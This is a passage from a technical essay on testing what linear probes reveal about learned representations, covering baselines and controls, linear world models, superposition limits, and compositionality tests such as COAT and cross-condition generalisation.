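The probe needs more examples to find the pattern in encoder B's codes, which raises the total even though the final predictions are similar. Sending the labels without a probe would take 2,322 bits.

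Description length can rank a real task and a control task correctly when accuracy does not. On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, the neural network that Voita and Titov used scored 93.7% on real parts of speech and 96.3% on the control task, which has random labels. But the real labels took 173 kilobits to send, compared with 302 for the random ones. On this layer, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly for eight of ten versions of the probe, while description length ranked them correctly for all ten. Pimentel and colleagues point out that description length still varies with prior assumptions about which weights are likely, and the online version depends on the training procedure and the batches.

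### An untrained encoder

The objects may be separable because of the encoder's architecture rather than its training. The control is to repeat the test with the same architecture, pairs and probe, but with several sets of random weights in the encoder. On Saanum and colleagues' videos, encoders with random weights scored only slightly above chance.

In language, untrained baselines often score much higher than that. Hewitt and Liang got 96.3% on parts of speech from a version of ELMo whose upper layers were untrained, almost as high as the 96.6% from the trained second layer. In a similar comparison, Voita and Titov got 97.8% from a trained layer and 95.7% from an untrained one, but sending the labels took about 50% more bits with the untrained layer. Both baselines kept ELMo's trained representations of single words, so neither was wholly untrained. For the same reason, if a vision encoder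 starts from a pretrained network, the tester should randomise the pretrained part too.

The L1 penalty depends on the scale of the codes, so the untrained-encoder baseline can look worse than it is if its codes have a smaller range. The tester should standardise the coordinates and choose λ separately for each encoder.

### Raw pixels and other surface cues

The same classifier should also run on the absolute pixel differences, without an encoder, to test whether it can get the answer from the pixels alone. Xie and colleagues include a pixel baseline in their test of compositionality.

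In the grid world, suppose each block fills its cell, which is 10 by 10 pixels, and the background is black. A push turns 100 pixels black and gives another 100 the block's colour. Adding up the absolute differences in each colour channel then gives 200 times the block's red, green and blue values, whichever cells were involved. With five distinct colours, a linear classifier can identify the block from these three sums without error, using only colour and no representation of objects.

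The pixel classifier has 7,500 inputs, so it has far more weights than a probe on 50 coordinates and can overfit more easily. Tuning λ helps. For a fairer match in size, a random linear map can turn each picture into 50 numbers before the absolute differences are taken.

If a difference probe scores no higher than the pixel baseline, its score is no evidence that training helped. The most useful scenes for the probe are therefore those where the pixel classifier does badly, for instance because the lighting varies or several objects share a colour.

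This failure has occurred in research on leaked test questions. Braun recounts that on several benchmarks, a classifier with no access to the language model could tell texts in its training data from texts outside it. The two sets came from different periods and differed in topic and style. A probe on the model's internal codes could exploit those differences too. Braun therefore asks for the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences alone. For a difference probe, that classifier's inputs might be the number of changed pixels, their average colour and the position of the changed region.

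### Matched sizes of movement

A probe can succeed by detecting only how far a block moved, as the code r + b showed, so the distances moved need to have the same distribution for every object. In 3D scenes, the tester should also compare how many pixels change when each object moves, since a cube near the camera changes more of the picture than a distant one.

Two quick checks show whether the size of |Δ| still affects the score. One is to fit the classifier to a single number, the length of |Δ|, which should give a score near chance. The other is to divide each |Δ| by its length before fitting. On the code r + b, every pair then becomes the number 1, and accuracy on two equally common blocks drops to 50%. The division fails if |Δ| is zero, which shows that the code ignores the move.

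If the videos already exist and the tester can't match the movements, the tester can instead shuffle labels within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a language model's reasoning will succeed. Success is more common for states early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles labels among states at the same position, which keeps the link between label and position but removes any other link between label and state. All 50 probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

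For a difference probe, each group would contain pairs with similar distances or similar numbers of changed pixels. In the earlier example, where red always moves three units and blue always moves one, every group contains only one label, so the shuffle changes nothing and the control scores 100%, the same as the probe.

A tester can also reverse the direction of the prediction, as Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) do in *Beyond Decodability*. They predict a model's internal codes from known features, then remove one feature and measure how much less of the variance is explained. A tester could predict |Δ| from the distance, position and identity of the moved block, then leave out identity. If the prediction gets no worse, identity adds nothing to what distance and position already explain. Shen and colleagues also warn against comparing probe scores for different properties. In one speech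 model, probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but this doesn't show that the speaker influences the code more.

### Held-out positions, colours and scenes

A random split puts the same positions, colours and scenes in both the training and test sets, so a probe can score well by learning cues specific to them. A stricter test leaves some of them out of the probe's training. For the grid, one could train the probe on moves within the three leftmost columns and test it on moves between the fourth and fifth. All pairs from one video should go in the same set.

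In the grid world, colour defines the label, so a block in a new colour has no correct label. If the labels are shapes, as they could be for the heart and the square, the tester can leave red hearts out of the probe's training data and check whether the probe still classifies them as hearts.

In *Beyond the Training Cameras*, Ding (2026) shows how much a random split can hide. The task was to predict the camera's viewing direction from images of a red and a blue sphere whose centres stayed at the same two pixels. Ding fitted linear probes to eight pretrained vision models, using images from cameras on circular paths. For comparison, a small neural network made the same prediction using only measurements such as the spheres' visible areas and the shapes of their shadows.

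The models' probes outperformed a baseline built on a few simple measurements only at unfamiliar camera positions. On new scenes with familiar positions, the baseline was as accurate as the probes. At positions well outside the training range, its average error rose to 63 degrees, where guessing gives 90. The probes' error stayed between 6 and 8 degrees for seven of the eight models and rose to 22 for the eighth.

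Those positions were new to the probe, but, as Ding notes, the models' own training may have included similar views. Holding positions out of the probe's training tests whether the code changes in a similar way everywhere. If they are also held out of the encoder's training, the test covers the encoder's ability to generalise as well. A lower score could then mean that the code changes differently at those positions or that the encoder fails to generalise to them. The same distinction applies to held-out objects.

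Changing the whole dataset is a harsher test. Lee and colleagues recall that GloVe word embeddings solved 75% of the analogies in one collection but less than 30% in a larger one. A difference-probe score is likewise specific to the scenes used to measure it.

### Several seeds and penalty strengths

The last rival explanation for a score is chance. The score can vary with the random start of the encoder's training, the split into training and test pairs, and the fitting of the probe. Small differences between scores often don't recur when the experiment is repeated. When Voita and Titov changed only the probe's random seed, ELMo's first layer scored 97.48% and its second 97.31% in one run, but in another the first scored 97.38% and the second 97.48%.

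Repeated encoder runs matter most for a claim about a training method, because splitting one encoder's codes many times still tests only that encoder. The tester should also report the score and the number of coordinates with non-zero weights over a range of penalty strengths λ. If model A beats model B at only one penalty strength, the result reflects the choice of penalty more than a difference between the models.

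Baseline scores vary too, and subtracting one adds its uncertainty to the result. Braun's method subtracted an estimated baseline from the probe's results and at first treated the estimate as exact. Its one significant result had p = 0.0075, but this rose to 0.0745, which is not significant, when the baseline's variation was included. If a model scores 70% with a standard error of 3 points and the pixel baseline scores 66% with a standard error of 4, and the errors are independent, the difference is 4 points with a standard error of 5, which is too uncertain to show that the encoder adds anything.

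| Control | Rival explanation | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Majority-class rate | The probe favours a common label | The score is close to that label's share of the pairs |
| Shuffled labels | Mistakes in the split or in tuning | Held-out accuracy stays above chance |
| Control task | The probe memorises individual moves | Random labels are almost as easy to predict as real ones |
| Untrained encoder | The architecture separates the objects without training | Training adds little to the score |
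| Raw pixel differences | The pictures already make the answer easy to read | Pixels score as high as the code |
| Matched sizes of movement | Some objects cause larger changes | The length of \|Δ\| alone predicts the object |
| Held-out positions, colours and scenes | The cue works only in familiar conditions | Accuracy falls steeply in new ones |
| Several seeds and penalty strengths | One run or setting was lucky | The ranking of models changes between runs or settings |

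## When linear readability and linear structure come apart

A score can pass every control in the table above and still mislead about how a code is organised. A linear probe can easily read a property from a code that mostly represents other things, and it can fail on a code that is an exact weighted sum of its features. Most research on these two problems probes the codes of single inputs, so not all of it applies to |Δ|.

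### Why random features are readable

A random feature is a number computed from a picture by a formula with random settings, such as the cosine of a random weighted sum of the pixels. An untrained encoder produces many such numbers. Kutluozen and colleagues use a classical result to show that a linear probe can recover almost any smooth property of the picture from enough of them.

The argument resembles an opinion poll. A smooth property, such as the red block's column, equals the average of all possible random features, each multiplied by a suitable coefficient. A probe on d features can use the same coefficients and average over those d, and its expected squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/d. To recover k properties with a total squared error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

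d = kK²R² / (εδ)

features. Here K limits the size of each feature, and R measures how hard the properties are to build from such features. With ten properties, K = 1, R = 3, an error of 0.1 and a 90% chance of success, the formula gives 9,000 features. That is more than most codes have, though fewer may do in practice.

Cover's count concerned arbitrary labels, which a probe can fit without predicting anything about new examples. These readouts also work on new pictures, so held-out accuracy can't distinguish them from readouts that reflect linear structure.

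### What a linear world model requires

Kutluozen and colleagues say that an encoder f is a linear world model of some factors if its code has the form

f(x) = W z̃(x) + μ + η(x),

where z̃ contains the factors, rescaled to be uncorrelated and equally variable, μ is a constant, and η is everything else in the code. η has to be uncorrelated with the factors, and its variance can be at most σ² times the variance that the factors contribute. If σ² is small, the code is little more than a linear picture of the factors.

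A linear world model need not be disentangled. The two-block code rotated by 30 degrees is a perfect linear world model, with σ² = 0, although each block's position affects both coordinates. Suppose instead that two of a code's 50 numbers hold the blocks' positions and the other 48 describe the lighting, all varying independently by the same amount. A linear probe recovers the positions exactly, but the code is a poor linear world model of the blocks because their positions account for only 2/50, or 4%, of its variance.

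### Three further tests

An ordinary probe predicts the factors from the code, and its R² is the forward R². Reverse predictivity swaps the two and predicts the whole code from the factors:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖f(x) − W_rev z(x) − μ‖² / E‖f(x) − E f(x)‖².

The numerator is the variance that the best linear prediction leaves unexplained, and the denominator is the code's total variance. For the code with 48 lighting numbers, the forward R² is 1 and the reverse R² is 0.04.

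Even perfectly encoded factors may be unable to reach a reverse R² of 1. A linear image of r factors fills at most r dimensions, so it can't explain more variance than the code's r leading principal components contain. (Principal components are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the codes vary along them.) If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along them, the ceiling is

C_r = (λ₁ + … + λ_r) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d).

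Dividing the reverse R² by this ceiling makes different encoders easier to compare.

Spectral concentration measures how well the factors linearly explain the leading components. The tester keeps the top r components, rescales them to equal variance, and averages the fraction of each component's variance that a linear function of the factors explains.

The last test is to fit a probe on pictures in one visual style and apply it to pictures in another style that have the same kinds of objects and positions. If the code represents position the same way in both styles, the probe should keep working.

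A low result on these tests counts against a linear world model of the chosen factors. A high result doesn't establish one.

### A simulation with known factors

Kutluozen and colleagues first tried the tests on a network whose inputs were made by passing just two factors through 256 random cosines. The network encoded each input as 1,024 numbers and learned to recover the two factors from that code with a linear readout. They trained some copies with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and others without it.

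| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Forward R² outside the probe's training region |
|---|---|---|---|
| trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.9935 | 1.000 |
| trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.7841 | 0.996 |
| untrained | about 1 | about 0.2 | 0.892 |

The forward score doesn't distinguish the three networks. In the untrained one, it was already close to 1 at a width of about 100. Weight decay probably matters because reading a factor from a direction with little variance takes large readout weights, so penalising those weights pushes the factors into the directions where the code varies most.

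Spectral concentration did less well here. In untrained networks it rose from 0.16 at a width of 4 to 0.71 at a width of 1,024, so wide networks could reach a fairly high value without any training.

### Pretrained encoders on SVG-World

For a more realistic test, Kutluozen and colleagues built SVG-World, which has 20,000 drawn scenes, each with four people and two animals. Half the scenes have an underwater style, with a dolphin and a turtle, and the other half have a Western style, with two horses. The probes predict the twelve coordinates that give the positions of the people and animals.

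The main encoder was DINOv3-B/16, a pretrained vision network. The table gives results for its 768-number summary vector, averaged over the two styles.

| Measure | Pretrained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Forward R², fixed ridge penalty | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Forward R², tuned ridge penalty | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse R² | 0.188 | 0.023 |
| Reverse R² as a share of its ceiling | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
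| Correlation on the other style | 0.46 | 0.10 |

More than half of the forward gap in the first row came from the choice of penalty. The untrained codes had 14 to 29 times less variance than the pretrained ones, so a fixed ridge (L2) penalty lowered their score, as an L1 penalty can. Tuning the penalty doubled the untrained score but barely changed the pretrained one.

The reverse scores changed very little with the penalty. The pretrained network scored well above the untrained one but was far from a linear world model, since most of the variance in its code is not a linear function of where the people and animals are.

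The probes also transferred only partly between styles. With a different summary of each picture (the average over its patches) and the fixed penalty, the pretrained network's correlation fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles, and the untrained network's fell from 0.51 to 0.23. Correlation is unaffected by errors of scale, and R² across styles was much lower. For the summary vector, R² was 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other, even after the researchers rescaled the predictions using half of the new style's pictures. Without pretraining, it was 0.01 and 0.02.

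Raw pixels were a stronger baseline than untrained weights. A linear probe on pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels reached a forward R² of 0.995, higher than for any of the encoders. The pixels' reverse R² was 0.42 of its ceiling, compared with 0.31 for DINOv3's summary vector and 0.47 for its patch average. So pretraining changed what the network does with these scenes, but it didn't make the positions readable, because a linear probe could already read them from the pixels.

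Five other pretrained transformers also had higher reverse scores than their untrained versions. The exceptions were on the other measures, where an untrained ResNet-50, an older type of network, had a slightly higher forward R² than the pretrained one (0.95 against 0.93) and transferred better across styles (0.46 against 0.27). Within the DINOv3 family, the forward R² rose from 0.855 in the smallest model to 0.914 in the largest, while the reverse R² fell from 0.257 to 0.169. The reverse R² may have fallen because larger models represent more things besides position.

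### Simple scenes and curved encodings

The untrained network often had better reverse scores on three standard image datasets. dSprites, the dataset used for the β-VAE metric, contains 2D shapes. 3D Shapes shows single objects in a coloured room, and MPI3D-realistic shows an object on a robotic arm. Each cell gives the score for the pretrained DINOv3-B/16 first.

| Dataset | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling |
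|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 |
| MPI3D-realistic | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.42 |

In these plain scenes, a few factors such as size and colour cause much of the variation in the pixels. An untrained network whose output stays close to its input keeps that variation, so its reverse R² is high although it has learned nothing. On 3D Shapes, the raw pixels had a reverse R² of 0.84. The grid of five blocks is just as plain, so an untrained encoder could also score high there, and a high reverse R² would need to be compared with the same baselines as a high probe score.

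The results also depend on how the tester represents the factors as numbers. For DINOv3 on 3D Shapes, the pretrained network's reverse R² was 0.559 below the untrained network's when cyclic factors were written as sines and cosines, but 0.075 above it when every factor was a plain index. Across three representations, the sign of the gap stayed the same for only four of six combinations of transformer and dataset.

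For example, suppose a single object rotates, its angle θ is equally likely to take any value, and the code is (cos θ, sin θ). The code contains only the angle, but its reverse R² is just 0.30 if the tester supplies θ as a number from 0 to 2π, because a straight line fits a circle badly. If the tester supplies the sine and cosine instead, the reverse R² is 1. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their measures give low scores to faithful but curved encodings and underrate factors stored in directions with little variance.

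Lee and colleagues list in their survey trained language models with curved encodings, which arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a spiral. They recommend that any claim of linear representation name the model, the layer, the feature and the dataset. The 3D Shapes result is a reason to also name the numerical form of the feature.

### Superposition

A linear probe can also fail on a code that is linear in its features. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility, which people often treat as the same thing. Linear representation means that the code is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one per feature. Linear accessibility means that a linear probe can recover each feature from that sum. Linear representation implies linear accessibility when the vectors are linearly independent,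 which requires at least as many dimensions as features. In superposition there are more features than dimensions, so linear representation doesn't guarantee linear accessibility.

Suppose three concepts, A, B and C, have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7), and at most two of the concepts are present at once.

| Concepts present | Code |
|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) |
| A | (1, 0) |
| B | (0, 1) |
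| C | (0.7, 0.7) |
| A and C | (1.7, 0.7) |
| B and C | (0.7, 1.7) |
| A and B | (1, 1) |

All seven codes are different, so a lookup table could map each code to its concepts. But the code for A and B together lies inside the triangle formed by the three codes that include C. Any flat boundary with those three codes on one side has the whole triangle on that side, including the code for A and B, so no linear probe can detect C correctly in every case.

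Nonlinear methods avoid the problem by using sparsity, meaning that few concepts are present at once. They search for a small combination of concepts that reproduces the whole code, instead of scoring each concept separately.

The weights of a working linear probe need not point in the same direction as the concept's vector. If two concepts have the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the exact probe for the first has weights (1, −1.33), because it must give 1 for the first vector and 0 for the second. Editing a code by adding those weights would raise the first concept by 2.78 but also lower the second by 2.22. Garg and colleagues prove that a probe's weights can be almost perpendicular to the concept's vector.

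### How many dimensions a linear readout needs

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) give an example with a million concepts, 100 of them active at once. They estimate that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery needs 20,000. A typical language model's code has 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for nonlinear recovery but not for linear recovery.

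The gap comes from interference. Suppose a probe reads a concept along that concept's own vector. Its output is the concept's value plus a small contribution from every other active concept whose vector isn't exactly perpendicular. With k active concepts, the contributions could all have the same sign, so each has to stay below ε/k to keep the total error below ε. Random vectors in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so d has to grow roughly as k². Garg and colleagues prove that no choice of linear probes can do much better:

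- Nonlinear recovery is possible with a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k), where m is the number of concepts.
- Linear recovery needs at least a number proportional to (k²/log k) log(m/k).

Adding a constant or an activation function to the probe hardly changes the second requirement.

The figures of 920 and 20,000 are rough because they assume the unknown constants in these formulas equal 1. In simulations, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that nonlinear recovery started to work at about twice the formula's value, which would be about 1,840 dimensions here. The linear figure of 20,000 is less certain. With an error tolerance of 0.5 and a 99% chance of success, Garg and colleagues' construction would use 2.6 million dimensions, more than one for each concept.

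These linear requirements are also for the worst case, in which the probes have to work for every possible set of 100 active concepts. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, asks what is needed for one typical set. Interference then partly cancels, because some contributions are positive and others negative. Without noise, it is enough to have

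d = (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ),

which grows with k instead of k². With the same tolerance and chance of success, this gives about 15,300 dimensions.

Reading one concept is easier than reading a million without error. With random vectors in 4,096 dimensions and 100 active concepts of strength 1, the interference has a standard deviation of √(100/4,096), or 0.16. A threshold of 0.5 is 3.2 standard deviations from both 0 and 1, so the probe makes a mistake on about 0.07% of inputs. On a test set where half the inputs contain the concept, it would be 99.9% accurate. But if all million concepts are equally common, each is present in 0.01% of inputs, and the probe would give about seven false alarms for every correct detection.

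### New combinations of familiar concepts

Superposition can stay hidden until concepts appear in new combinations. If A and B never occur together in the training data, the rule "C is present if the two coordinates add up to more than 1.2" is right for all six remaining codes. When A and B occur together without C, the sum is 2, so the rule wrongly detects C. Every other linear rule that fits the six codes makes the same mistake, because the new code lies inside the triangle formed by the three codes that contain C.

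Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on a larger scale with synthetic codes. The task was to decide whether the first concept's value was above 0.5. In training, the first concept appeared only alongside concepts from the first half of the list, and in the test only alongside concepts from the second half. They compared a linear probe with two methods that search for a sparse explanation of each code. One received the true concept vectors, and the other had to learn them from data.

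| Method | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|
| sparse search with the true vectors | about 0.97 |
| sparse search with learned vectors, up to 500 concepts | 0.92 |
| linear probe in the same comparison | 0.83 |

Another experiment used 100 concepts, ten of them active, and codes of 47 numbers. Accuracy was 0.88 for learned vectors and 0.68 for the linear probe, so the codes contained information that the probe missed.

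Learned vectors lost their advantage when there were many more concepts, because the method no longer found the right ones. At 10,000 concepts, the linear probe did better on this task. But its estimates of all the concepts had an average correlation (MCC) below 0.1 with the truth, so a method can score well on one label while failing on nearly all the others.

New combinations may explain only part of the drop in the probe's accuracy. The first concept was present in every test input but absent from some training inputs, and telling a value of 0.4 from 0.6 is harder than telling 0 from 0.6. The effect may also be smaller in real models. On text classification with codes from the language model Pythia-70M, the method with learned vectors scored 92.38% and a linear probe 92.21%, though that test didn't hold out any combinations.

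### When the model itself reads the code nonlinearly

A simpler reason a linear probe can fail is that nothing in training made the information linear. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a small transformer to divide whole numbers modulo 97, with a small neural network in place of the usual linear output layer. The model got about 95% of new problems right, while a linear probe on the same codes got about 20%. Guessing would get about 1%.

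In some other training runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and then the linear probe succeeded too. Saurez and colleagues conclude that a linear output layer forces a model to store information in linear form, while a nonlinear one only allows it.

The contrastive world model (CWM) in Saanum and colleagues' study resembles the second case. Its predictor is nonlinear, so it doesn't need a linearly readable code. That makes the CWM's near-perfect scores on the simpler datasets more surprising. It also means the scores of about 70% on the harder ones don't show that the predictor lacked information about the objects.

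### What carries over to absolute differences

The argument about random features partly applies to difference probes. The absolute difference of a random feature between two frames is a random feature of the pair, so a wide enough untrained encoder could in principle give a high difference-probe score. This would happen only if "which object changed" can be built from such features, which is not guaranteed. The untrained encoders in the same study did badly, so random features are a poor explanation of the CWM's scores, but they could matter in a much wider encoder.

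A difference probe is even less useful than an ordinary probe for judging whether objects dominate the code, because subtraction removes whatever the two frames share. In the code with 48 lighting numbers, the lighting is the same in both frames, so those 48 entries of |Δ| are zero and the probe identifies the moved block perfectly, even though the reverse R² is still 0.04. Measuring how much of the code concerns the objects requires computing reverse predictivity on the codes of single frames, with the objects' positions as factors.

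The transfer test needs almost no change. The tester fits the difference probe on pairs in one style and tests it on pairs in another. Subtraction removes any constant offset between the styles, which Kutluozen and colleagues had to correct for, but it doesn't remove differences in scale.

The results on superposition carry over least. They assume that few features are active at once, but every frame contains all five blocks, each with a position. The change between two frames is sparse, however, because only one block moves. If the code is linear in the positions, a push changes a single feature, so no other change can interfere with it. The bounds don't cover the next step, where the probe discards the signs, but the earlier code with five blocks in two coordinates shows that a difference probe can still be perfect when the blocks are in superposition.

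The interference returns when several objects move at once, as they do in ordinary video. If the red and blue blocks in that code each move one unit right, |Δ| is (1, 1). The same probe gives red and blue a score of 1 each, orange 1.24, and yellow and green 1.4, so the highest scores go to blocks that didn't move.

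## Testing for compositional structure directly

A difference probe can reach perfect accuracy even if the same change to an object affects the code differently from scene to scene. Testing for a compositional code therefore means checking two predictions: making the same change in two scenes should shift both codes by the same vector, and a readout trained on some arrangements of the objects should work on arrangements left out of training.

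### A shift that reverses

Suppose a red block and a blue block slide along separate rows, each with a left and a right column. The code for each frame has three coordinates. The first is 1 if the blocks are in different columns and 0 if they are in the same column. The second is 1 if the blue block is on the right and 0 if it is on the left. The third is 0.2 if the red block is on the right and 0 if it is on the left.

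| Red block | Blue block | Code |
|---|---|---|
| left | left | (0, 0, 0) |
| right | left | (1, 0, 0.2) |
| left | right | (1, 1, 0) |
| right | right | (0, 1, 0.2) |

The absolute difference between the encoded frames, |Δ|, is always (1, 0, 0.2) when red moves and (1, 1, 0) when blue moves, so a linear probe on |Δ| scores 100%. But moving red to the right shifts the code by (1, 0, 0.2) when blue is on the left and by (−1, 0, 0.2) when blue is on the right. The largest component of the shift changes sign depending on where blue is, and taking absolute values hides this.

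The second prediction fails too. A linear readout of red's column can be perfect on all four arrangements, because the third coordinate encodes red's column. But in scenes with blue on the left, the first coordinate separates red's two columns five times as widely as the third, so a readout trained only on those scenes relies mostly on the first. That readout is wrong every time blue is on the right. A random split of the frames would not reveal this failure, because all four arrangements would appear in both the training and test sets.

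### Adding the same objects to two scenes

Xie and colleagues tested the first prediction in 2022 with the Compositional Object Algebra Test (COAT). They used CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes of simple 3D objects, and varied the background colour so that models had to encode the background too.

Each test has four pictures. Picture B is picture A with some objects added, such as two blue cubes. Picture D is picture C with the same objects added in the same places. In a compositional code,

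z_B − z_A + z_C = z_D,

so the four codes form a parallelogram. Checking this requires no decoder, no slots and no labels for the other objects in the scene.

Trained models never fit the equation exactly, so the test measures the error L = ‖z_B − z_A + z_C − z_D‖. The error can be small just because all of a model's codes lie close together. COAT corrects for this by comparing L with the average error when a random picture D̂ replaces D:

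COAT = 1 − L(A, B, C, D) / (average of L(A, B, C, D̂)).

A score of 1 means a perfect parallelogram, and 0 means that D fits no better than a random picture. The same calculation works for moves. In the reversing code, starting from (1, 1, 0) and adding red's shift with blue on the left predicts (2, 1, 0.2). The true code is (0, 1, 0.2), so the error is 2. The four possible codes are on average 1.67 away from the prediction, so the score is 1 − 2/1.67, or −0.20. Xie and colleagues also report a version that uses the angle between the two shifts and ignores their lengths.

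A code can form perfect parallelograms by leaving things out. If it recorded only the number of objects, adding two blue cubes would always shift it by 2, but it would contain nothing about colour or position. COAT therefore also compares D with hard negatives, which are wrong pictures that closely resemble it:

- D with one object missing or replaced.
- D with one object's colour, material, shape or size changed.
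- The picture made by computing B − A + C pixel by pixel.

A model receives a score only if, for every kind of hard negative, the true D fits better than the wrong picture in significantly more than half of the tests. This is a low bar, since with 1,600 tests and a significance level of 0.005, about 53% is enough.

The test includes a pixel-level negative because raw pixels are already fairly compositional. If no object hides another, adding a cube changes the same pixels by nearly the same amounts in both scenes. Xie and colleagues therefore searched 100,000 scenes for cases with strong occlusion, where objects block the view of one another. Using these cases lowered the raw pixels' score from 97.18 to 75.47 (a perfect parallelogram scores 100).

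They also tried the test on two codes they knew to be compositional. One listed every object's attributes, and the other multiplied that list by a random invertible matrix W, which mixed all the attributes together. Both scored perfectly, because the parallelogram equation still holds when every term is multiplied by W. A high COAT score is therefore no evidence that objects have separate coordinates.

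### Slot Attention against raw pixels

A code with slots should do well on COAT if its empty slots all look alike, because adding a cube then fills an empty slot in each scene with the same content and shifts both codes equally. Xie and colleagues' models mostly fell short of this. The table gives means and standard errors over five training runs, all on scenes with strong occlusion.

| Code | Parallelogram score | Angle score |
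|---|---|---|
| raw pixels | 75.47 | 36.28 |
| Slot Attention | 48.55 ± 14.11 | 21.53 ± 10.73 |
| Slot Attention, duplicate slots removed | 60.70 ± 15.55 | 31.18 ± 8.01 |
| Slot Attention, duplicate and invisible slots removed | 77.07 ± 0.72 | 43.12 ± 0.78 |
| IODINE (another slotted model) | 47.52 ± 0.29 | 16.33 ± 0.33 |
| MoCo v2 (contrastive, no slots) | failed a hard negative | 14.05 ± 1.25 |
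| auto-encoder and β-TC-VAE (no slots) | failed a hard negative | failed a hard negative |

Slot Attention often assigned two slots to one object. It also had "invisible" slots, which contributed nothing to the reconstructed picture but whose content still varied. Xie and colleagues found the duplicates by comparing slots and replaced them with the average of the other slots. Finding the invisible slots required the model's decoder, so the score of 77.07 depends on the decoder as well as the code.

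The standard metric for slotted models did not detect these faults. It compares the decoded outlines of objects with the true outlines, and Slot Attention scored 95.53% on it. A duplicate slot barely affects the outlines but disrupts the arithmetic on codes.

The comparison with pixels is weaker evidence against the models than it looks. The Slot Attention runs varied so much that the 27-point gap is only about 1.9 standard errors, although IODINE's similar gap is far more certain. The score also favours pixels, because B − A + C gets every pixel right except where objects overlap. Raw pixels could never pass the pixel-level hard negative, because it fits their parallelogram exactly. Slot Attention passed it even before the clean-up, so its code reflected something about overlapping objects that pixel arithmetic does not. After the clean-up, Slot Attention led the pixels by only 1.6 points,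 which is too small a difference to be sure of with five runs.

Slot Attention's performance also depended on how varied its training data was. Its cleaned-up score fell to 64.82 when Xie and colleagues trained it on cluttered scenes whose objects shared a colour and material.

These results are for 2022 models trained on simple scenes. *LinSlot*, which is more recent, tests changes to an object's attributes instead of added objects. If a red object turns blue in one picture and a different red object turns blue in another, the two objects' slots should shift in the same direction. Across several slotted models and three sets of CLEVR-style scenes, the cosine between such shifts was 0.56 to 0.75, compared with 0.15 to 0.22 for changes to different attributes. On the more realistic MOVi-C scenes, the corresponding figures were only 0.22 and 0.10, which *LinSlot* attributes to slots that split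 or merged objects.

A tester can reuse the five-block frames made for a difference probe. Two pairs of frames that show the same push of the red block, with the other blocks in different places, give the four codes for one parallelogram. A good hard negative is a frame in which a different block moved or the red block moved the other way.

### Training a readout in one condition and testing it in another

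Neuroscience has an established test for the second prediction. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) train a linear classifier to read a variable in some conditions and test it in the conditions left out of training. They average the accuracy over every choice of training conditions and call this cross-condition generalisation performance. The reversing code scores 0% on this measure for red's column.

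Their parallelism score measures the geometry behind this by comparing the directions in which the code shifts when the variable changes under different conditions. The cosine between these shifts is −0.92 for the reversing code and 1 for a code with identical shifts. When the conditions can be paired in several ways, the researchers report the highest value.

Bernardi and colleagues applied both measures to 1,378 neurons recorded in two monkeys, in the hippocampus and two areas of the prefrontal cortex. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. The right action, and whether it earned a reward, depended on the image and on which of two contexts was active. The context switched without warning every 50 to 70 trials. Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, which can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. Context, reward and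 action are three of these splits.

Just before an image appeared, a linear classifier could read most of the 35 splits from the neurons, but very few splits generalised across conditions. Context and reward from the previous trial generalised in all three areas. The previous action generalised only in the prefrontal areas, although a classifier could also read it in the hippocampus. After the image appeared, a classifier could read context in one prefrontal area with about 90% accuracy when tested in the ordinary way, but generalisation across conditions was at chance. The reversing code shows the same gap between readability and transfer.

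Bernardi and colleagues also found that generalisation for context was worse on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, while ordinary accuracy showed no significant change. But the data don't show that mistakes affected one measure more than the other. In the prefrontal areas, generalisation fell by 0.069 and 0.065, and ordinary accuracy fell by nearly as much, 0.063 and 0.053, with a standard deviation about three times as large.

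A small artificial network gave a clearer result because the researchers knew what it had learned. They trained it on handwritten digits from 1 to 8 to report whether each digit was odd or even and whether it was above 4. There are 35 ways to split the eight digits into two groups of four, and a linear classifier could separate the groups almost perfectly for every split using the network's last hidden layer. But the classifier generalised significantly better than chance only for the two splits the network was trained to report.

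The result can also fall below chance, as it does in the reversing code. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* describes a classifier trained to tell from neural activity whether a person's own position on a screen was left or right. When applied to the position of prey, it was correct 73% of the time for prey the person had chosen, but only 32% for prey they hadn't. The paper interprets the 32% as an inverted axis, meaning the two codes are still regularly related even though the original readout does worse than guessing.

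### Generalising without a perfectly regular code

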